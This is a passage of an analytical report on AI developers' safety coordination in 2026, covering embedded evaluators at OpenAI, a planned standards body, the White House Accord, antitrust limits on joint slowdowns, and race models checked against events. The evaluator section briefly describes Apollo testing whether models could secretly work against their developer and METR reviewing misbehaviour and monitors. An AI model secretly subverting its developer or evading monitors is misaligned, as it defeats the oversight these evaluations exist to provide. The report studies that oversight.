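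### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI had tried a limited version before its public pledge took effect. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

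On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Access to that run's model versions, training records and monitoring records; a broader test of monitors still needs agreement |
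| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI; a second assessment of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this design, in which an outsider tries to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. It had also warned that such work might achieve little if the findings didn't influence development decisions.

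Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

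The assessors still have far less access than employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they can't read Slack, the company's internal chat, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, the job Amodei put first. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and quotes OpenAI's admission that METR's task is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support these points.

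OpenAI also presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz observes, did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz considers the assessors well chosen and the work worthwhile, and hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. OpenAI describes them as a first phase. The assessments are reasonable as pilots, but they don't yet provide the ongoing, employee-like access that was promised.

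A dispute over three dismissals has made that promise harder to trust. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. A company spokesperson said they had broken policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

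Both accounts can be true, since a message to an evaluator might contain information that the employee had no permission to share. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones. If he is right, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

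After OpenAI published its terms in November, all three researchers said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that, in his last week at OpenAI, auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. The researchers have a grievance against their former employer, but their testimony is not needed to see that the contracts differ from the pledge.

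GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It proposes starting with model alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and those agents' security controls and permissions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to this outside standard. OpenAI's first round concentrates on alignment, and in at least two of the four cases it lasts for a fixed period.

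METR now works at both companies, but it cannot tell either one what it learns in confidence about the other. Anthropic has also closed off the embedded team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators could help rivals learn sooner about each other's progress, but METR could do this only if it were free to publish the relevant findings. That freedom was limited in METR's November review of Anthropic, where redactions kept the company's forecasts for future models from the public.

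### A standards body run by three rivals

Separate contracts would be easier to compare if the companies had to meet one written standard. In July, Hassabis proposed a body backed by the American government to set one. He compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

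The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says SAFA would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release. The companies hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, about a leading role.

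A common benchmark could give terms such as "significant" help with a weapon the same meaning in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks. Outsiders could then see when a company had failed to keep its own promise, though it is less clear whether that company would face any consequences.

The comparison with FINRA is weak on this point. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The Information reported in September that the three AI companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted federal supervision, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Without a law requiring membership, SAFA could sanction only companies that chose to join, and those companies could leave.

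Meta looks like the most important absentee. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and says each company should be responsible for its own products. xAI isn't among the three planners either, although Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay. If both stay out, SAFA's rules would not cover two of the five largest American users of AI compute or any Chinese developer.

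The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch, charter or appointed chief executive was publicly known by early December.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought in companies that had stayed away from the standards body. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

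Zuckerberg could sign the Accord without giving up his objection to joint standards, because a company that hires its own auditor is still responsible for its own products. The Accord, as quoted by Formosa Deportiva, encourages developers to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording could cover METR's six staff at Anthropic or a consultant who visits for a week. More of the leading American companies support the Accord than supported the September pledges, but it commits them to less.

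The Accord has had some effect, or has at least given companies a reason to cite. OpenAI said its four assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, including what it called an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Altman had promised outside evaluators 17 days before the signing, so the Accord can't be the only cause of the assessments. The evidence of its influence would be stronger if a company that had made no such pledge, such as Meta or xAI, admitted an outside evaluator and let it publish.

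### Whether pacing in one country is enough

These arrangements mainly concern American companies. In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. In November he said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By his figures, a delay that long could use up the entire American lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

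Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while pursuing agreement on safety. He supports three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz, and has praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

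The main objection from Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project is about how much time safety research needs. They don't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and they expect the work to take many years of slowdown. The American lead isn't long enough for that, so they think an agreement with China is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

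Their plan would give up part of the lead before China had agreed to anything, which is the risk Amodei wants to avoid. But by their estimates, his own proposal might gain little time. They calculate that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because such a limit doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe.

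## Whether competition law allows rivals to coordinate on safety

American developers that agreed to slow AI development might be breaking US competition (antitrust) law, whatever China did. The law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and companies that slow down together compete less on speed. They can exchange warnings about attacks with little legal risk, but the risk grows as they move towards agreements about when to release models or how fast to train them.

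### What the law condemns and what it weighs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, explains the two methods courts use to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

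Some agreements between rivals are illegal per se, which means a court does not ask whether they did any harm. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or restrict output for no purpose except to limit competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, looking at the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

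A safety motive doesn't protect an agreement from either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

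Under competition law, the benefits that count are normally benefits to competition, such as a better product. This rule is a serious obstacle to agreements to slow development. Customers gain from a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but the victims of a botnet or an engineered virus may never have bought anything from the developer. A court may therefore be unable to weigh the most important benefit of a slowdown.

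The law lets companies act alike if each decides for itself. If Anthropic sees OpenAI pause and then pauses too, that is not an agreement, so the unspoken cooperation in the repeated-game models is mostly legal. Written terms on who holds back and until when would be the best public evidence of mutual restraint, but they would be legally riskier because they would also be a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement.

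### Four kinds of cooperation

Exchanging jailbreaks carries the least antitrust risk, because the company that receives one can repair its model without either company discussing prices, customers or plans. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, compares these exchanges to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the American authorities have long accepted. The Frontier Model Forum limits who may use shared information and for what purposes, which helps keep the risk of its own exchange low.

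A warning becomes legally riskier if it reveals how capable an unreleased model is or when it will be released. This is a problem for pacing because, in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on that kind of information.

A common testing standard would normally come under the rule of reason. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law, while another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Such a standard could shut out competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model reaches the market.

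The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be less likely to break competition law if it published its tests, let any developer join and left each company to decide on its own releases. The legal risk would be greater if only the founding companies could afford the tests, or if they agreed not to rent computing power to developers that failed them.

A joint delay is harder to defend. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release their next models before March, customers would wait for products that competition might have brought sooner, which looks like a restriction of output. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

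A delay tied to a specific repair would have a better chance under competition law. If two unreleased models could both exploit a flaw in widely used software, their developers might agree to postpone release for ten days while the software's maintainers issued a fix. They could argue that the delay was short and served a legitimate joint project. A court might still ask why each company couldn't have waited on its own.

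A cap on training is probably the riskiest of the four. Under Amodei's September plan, companies might jointly limit their training compute, the structure of their training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. That resembles manufacturers agreeing on how many machines each may run. The companies could reply that customers don't buy training compute, and that a cap would free resources to make models more reliable. But the cap is meant to make capabilities improve more slowly than they would under competition, and these companies compete mainly on capability.

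A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid much of this difficulty. If Congress imposed the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed in November, for example, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between laboratories. He said the government would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

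Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), answered three days later. He said that when companies ask Washington for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", as reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

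A month earlier, in August, Ferguson had called the rivalry between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A joint slowdown would reduce the activity he took as a sign of healthy competition.

Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. He also said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

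Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws dealt with dangerous and defective products and contained no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security".

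Officials of both parties thus agreed that ordinary safety work did not need a waiver. Conversations about threats may well be legal already, but Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and none of the four said rivals could lawfully do that. His wording blurred the difference, since a waiver for "conversations" sounds much narrower than permission to act on whatever the companies decide in them.

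The industry was divided too. Like Altman, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, at least for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has an interest in the matter because it would have to compete under any such rules, but competition lawyers raise the same concern about standards, that they can exclude rivals.

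### Guidance, reviews and exemptions

In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output, costs or business plans. Information about a jailbreak fits that technical category fairly well, unlike a model's release date.

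For anything less familiar, companies can ask about a specific plan. In a business review, they describe what they intend to do and the Department of Justice tells them whether it currently expects to challenge it. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. The main routes differ in how much they protect:

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement, like the one of 2014 | A general description of cooperation that the agencies are unlikely to challenge | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
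| Business review letter or advisory opinion | An answer about one plan | The same lawsuits, and any conduct outside the plan |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and lower damages if the companies notify the authorities | Most limits on what each company does in its own research |
| New exemption from Congress | Protection for whatever conduct the law describes | Foreign competition law |

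Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Their answers are anonymous and the Chamber is a business lobby, so this isn't a representative survey. One expert argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repair an outdated law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver.

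The companies have a reasonable complaint about unclear rules. In December 2024 the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for low-risk projects. They took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. The research group ICLE recommended a safe zone for joint research below a market share of 25 per cent, which would probably exclude a project involving the three leading developers. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, and by early December no replacement or new guidance on AI safety was publicly known.

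An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement is exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A shared test could plausibly meet those conditions, but a cap on training would be much harder to justify. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Like a training cap, that agreement limited technical development rather than prices, though a training cap would restrict the source of the hazard instead of a safeguard against it.

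### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the plaintiffs are from Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

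The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They say the companies made this agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs say the talks began months earlier and cite the July statement by employees of frontier companies. They don't object if one company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

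There is little public evidence of an agreement, since the executives made parallel promises without a common limit or date, and the employees couldn't commit their employers. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that subscribers lost anything, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept announcing new models that month. The plaintiffs accept that the most costly restraints of the autumn were decisions by single companies.

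The case could still matter if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Lehane has confirmed that the three laboratories held private talks on safety, and records of those talks would show whether the laboratories discussed release dates or training.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to separate the claims. That ruling was procedural, and by early December there was no publicly known decision on whether the companies had an agreement.

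Even a weak antitrust case may discourage companies from coordinating, because American courts triple the damages in private suits. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers a dollar a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The penalty for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is at most $1 million. On these figures, a company would risk far more by agreeing to a joint slowdown than by breaking its published safety framework.

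### How much the law has prevented

Competition law has slowed some cooperation, including the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which took a year to prepare with lawyers. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, was asked in April about the exchange between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on model copying. He declined to discuss it but said his team monitored such matters, which is unlikely to have reassured careful company lawyers.

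But the exchange went ahead without a waiver, as did the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 and the planning of a standards body. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to another article on Mondaq. Competition law seems to have affected how companies cooperated in these ways more than whether they did.

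Competition law better explains why developers have not agreed to a joint delay or a cap on training, since such agreements carry real legal risk. But nobody has publicly identified a joint delay that companies agreed on and then abandoned on legal advice. Such advice is confidential, so outsiders might not hear of one. Other obstacles, such as Zuckerberg's opposition to joint standards, are easier to see.

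Woodward's remark that no laboratory had asked for a meeting suggests that some companies were complaining about the law before finding out what it allowed. The evidence is limited because he spoke only five days after Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. They may have done so after Woodward spoke, or they may have approached other officials.

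Two developers could find out where the limits of competition law are by asking the Department of Justice for a business review of a narrow plan, such as a ten-day joint delay while others repair a dangerous software flaw. If the department objected, they would have good evidence that the law was in the way. No developer is publicly known to have requested such a review. Asking for a broad exemption is a poor way to find the limits, since Congress may never grant one.

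## Race models and the small-number argument checked against the record

Events up to early December 2026 clearly support one of the nine predictions drawn from the race models and contradict another. Three more have partial support, and four have not really been tested. The evidence also favours a modest version of the small-number argument. Having few leading developers made agreements easier to arrange, but governments organised most of the agreements that many companies joined.

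| | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrower lead lowers safety | Partly supported |
| 2 | A new competitor at the frontier moves resources from safety to speed | Untestable |
| 3 | Developers cut more corners against a rival they fear | Untestable |
| 4 | Knowing more about rivals' unreleased models makes restraint last longer | Untestable so far |
| 5 | Mutual restraint collapses soon after a visible breach | Untestable |
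| 6 | Commitments loosen as the race seems close to its end | Partly supported |
| 7 | A credible slowdown by one company leads rivals to slow down | Contradicted so far |
| 8 | Cooperation begins where cheating gains little and trusting costs little | Supported |
| 9 | Companies become readier to pace together when they see more danger | Partly supported |

### Narrow leads and safety effort

The leading model has changed often since early 2024. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of general capability and works out which model led at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of the 17, at 98 days.

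These figures count models, and the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. By Epoch AI's dates, o1-mini and o1 together kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days, and o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro kept it there for 161 days in 2025. But the margins became very small. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models 0.3 points apart on the index, and in June Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

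Some safety work suffered as leads shrank. After Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week. Google's late model card and the reports of shortened tests for o3 both date from the spring of 2025, just after o1 lost first place. In 2026, however, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, nearly as long as the median lead, when its best model and OpenAI's were almost level. A leader that followed the formula of Armstrong and colleagues would not have given up that much time.

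The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute gives a broader view of safety effort. Besides safety frameworks, its reviewers grade five other domains against an absolute standard, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and three of the domains from the latest one:

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
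|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D− | F |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four received a lower grade the second time and only Meta received a higher one. A one-step change may reflect the reviewers as much as the company. The low grades also partly reflect failure to answer the survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and Mistral said the index does not suit its way of developing models.

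The three developers competing for first place have the best safety grades, though they should have the worst if close competition alone made companies careless. They also have more money and staff for safety than most of the others, so the ranking doesn't prove that competition does no harm. In the version of Armstrong's model where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk, which fits the ranking.

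*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers only modest support for that idea. Its two preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and participants' risk preferences, both failed, so it relies on exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The clearest result was that participants imitated unsafe moves. In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. The effect of being ahead or behind was less certain, and was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

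Few studies directly measure how competition affects testing at real companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers that delay a release for more tests may lose customers to less cautious rivals. It also says evidence is limited on how well the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

### Four predictions without a proper test

The second prediction is about the effect of a new competitor. xAI and DeepSeek both reached or approached the frontier after 2023, but no established developer has published how it divided staff or compute between speed and safety before and after their arrival.

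The theory is also less settled than it seemed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that companies share a fixed pool of resources. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each laboratory has its own compute and chooses how much to devote to capability research. In this model, faster research brings a laboratory closer to a commercial prize but increases the risk of a disaster that would ruin them all.

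In this model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. The required reduction is the sum of three parts: *r*, because waiting delays the laboratory's reward; (*N* − 1)*r*, because it counts only its own share of the danger among *N* laboratories; and κ(*N* − 1)π, because waiting lowers its chance of winning the prize. κ measures how much arriving early helps a laboratory win, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, the sum is 0.25 + 0.5 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a single rule for the whole industry, the required reduction would be only 0.25 per cent a month, because some laboratory wins the prize however fast they all move.

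| Arrangement | Danger a month of delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| A common rule for three laboratories | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan presents the figures as an illustration, and some of the inputs are guesses from a published scenario. The direction of the effect also depends on the table's assumption that the same total danger is divided among more laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds danger, each may do less research as the number of laboratories grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A fall in one company's safety share would therefore support some models of entry but not others.

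The companies' documents give some support to the third prediction. OpenAI's charter promised help only to a rival that shared its values and took safety seriously, and the exception in Anthropic's first safety framework concerned a reckless rogue state. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But testing the prediction against conduct would require two cases in which the same developer faced a trusted rival and a feared one under similar pressure, and nobody has found such a pair.

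Testing the fourth prediction requires companies that know different amounts about each other. Embedded evaluators arrived only in the autumn of 2026, and redactions still hide most of what they learn about unreleased models. OpenAI's published progress figures may allow a first test, if its rivals respond by lengthening or shortening their own testing. The fifth prediction has not been tested because there has been no mutual restraint to breach.

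### Commitments, slowdowns and shared danger

Developers gradually weakened their promises to stop. Anthropic added its first exception, for cases where competitors were careless, in October 2024, and ended its firm pledge to pause in February 2026. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of process, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by reducing them further.

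The Safety Index reviewers reached a similar judgement, and the Future of Life Institute now advises Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said the companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with suitable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

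However, the evidence for the index ends before the summer's incidents. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside evaluators, OpenAI has begun to write safety cases before large training runs, and Anthropic has introduced its 14-day wait. They did this while Amodei was saying that AI was already helping to build its successors. On the simple repeated-game argument, companies that expect the game to end soon should be less willing to bind themselves. The firm pledges to pause have not returned, though, perhaps because a pause takes up more of a company's time than an evaluator does.

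No rival clearly matched another company's training pause, which counts against the seventh prediction. Gan's model suggests why the number of companies matters. If *N* laboratories start at about the same speed and one slows slightly, the others also slow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each laboratory would have without it. Below that threshold, they speed up. The threshold is zero for two laboratories, so the other always slows, but it rises to 3 for three laboratories and 15 for five.

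This conclusion is provisional because outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, so rivals may not find it credible, and because by early December rivals had known about it for little more than five weeks. When Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, a smaller commitment than the delay, Altman matched the promise within a day.

Askell and colleagues' eighth prediction fits the order of events best. Forum members signed an agreement to exchange warnings in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models that summer, but no two developers have agreed to delay anything. The prediction was fairly easy to get right, because most theories would predict that rivals start with the steps that require the least sacrifice, and competition law also makes warnings legally safer than joint delays.

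Willingness to pace rose after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the ninth prediction. Employees signed their joint statement within two weeks, and Amodei named the attack as a reason for his September essay. Zuckerberg still opposed coordination, and nobody accepted a joint limit. AI was also advancing faster in those months, so the attack may not have been the main cause of the rise. Faster safety research, the other half of the prediction, might help less than hoped. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger grows in proportion to how far the leader is above the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as development.

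### How safety frameworks spread

The race to the top is a competing account. Amodei says it can work through hiring, through rivals adopting published safety techniques, and through detailed risk reports that help the public oversee the industry. Safety frameworks are a good test because their dates are known.

| Period | New frameworks | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to mid-May 2024 | 3 (Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google) | No common deadline |
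| 21 May 2024 to March 2025 | 9 | The Seoul promise, with a deadline in February 2025 |
| March to December 2025 | 0 | No new common deadline for the companies still without one |
| First half of 2026 | None from the nine companies in the index; five of them published fuller versions | Deadlines under American and European law |

Imitation explains the first period best. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, five months before the Seoul summit. Google's case is less clear because its framework appeared days before the summit opened.

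The summit explains the second period better. Nine companies published within ten months of making a dated promise to governments, compared with three in the eight months before, and then no others did. If companies had been publishing to attract recruits and customers, some of the remaining signatories should have followed during 2025. But eight of the 20 signatories missed the deadline, so the summit's influence was limited too.

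Law seems to have changed what frameworks contained more than how many companies had one. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines. Amodei's recruits may have influenced some practices, but he gives no dated case of a rival adopting a framework because of them.

Competitor-contingent clauses, which let a developer loosen its safeguards depending on what its competitors do, spread faster than the safety frameworks did. Three leading developers wrote one between October 2024 and April 2025, although no summit or law called for one. They may have copied each other, or each may have reacted separately to growing competition. If they did copy each other, imitation spread these clauses at least as well as it had spread the safeguards.

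### Who joined what

The next table shows which developers took part in the main arrangements. Governments started the first four, and the companies started the last four.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House Accord 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | Cross-evaluation 2025 | Embedded evaluators 2026 | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
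| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
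| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

xAI joined three of the four government arrangements, one of them in part, and none of the companies' own. Meta joined three from governments and one from the companies. If the size of the group were the main thing that mattered, these two should have found it as easy to join their rivals as to join a summit. They probably had more reason to please a government than a competitor.

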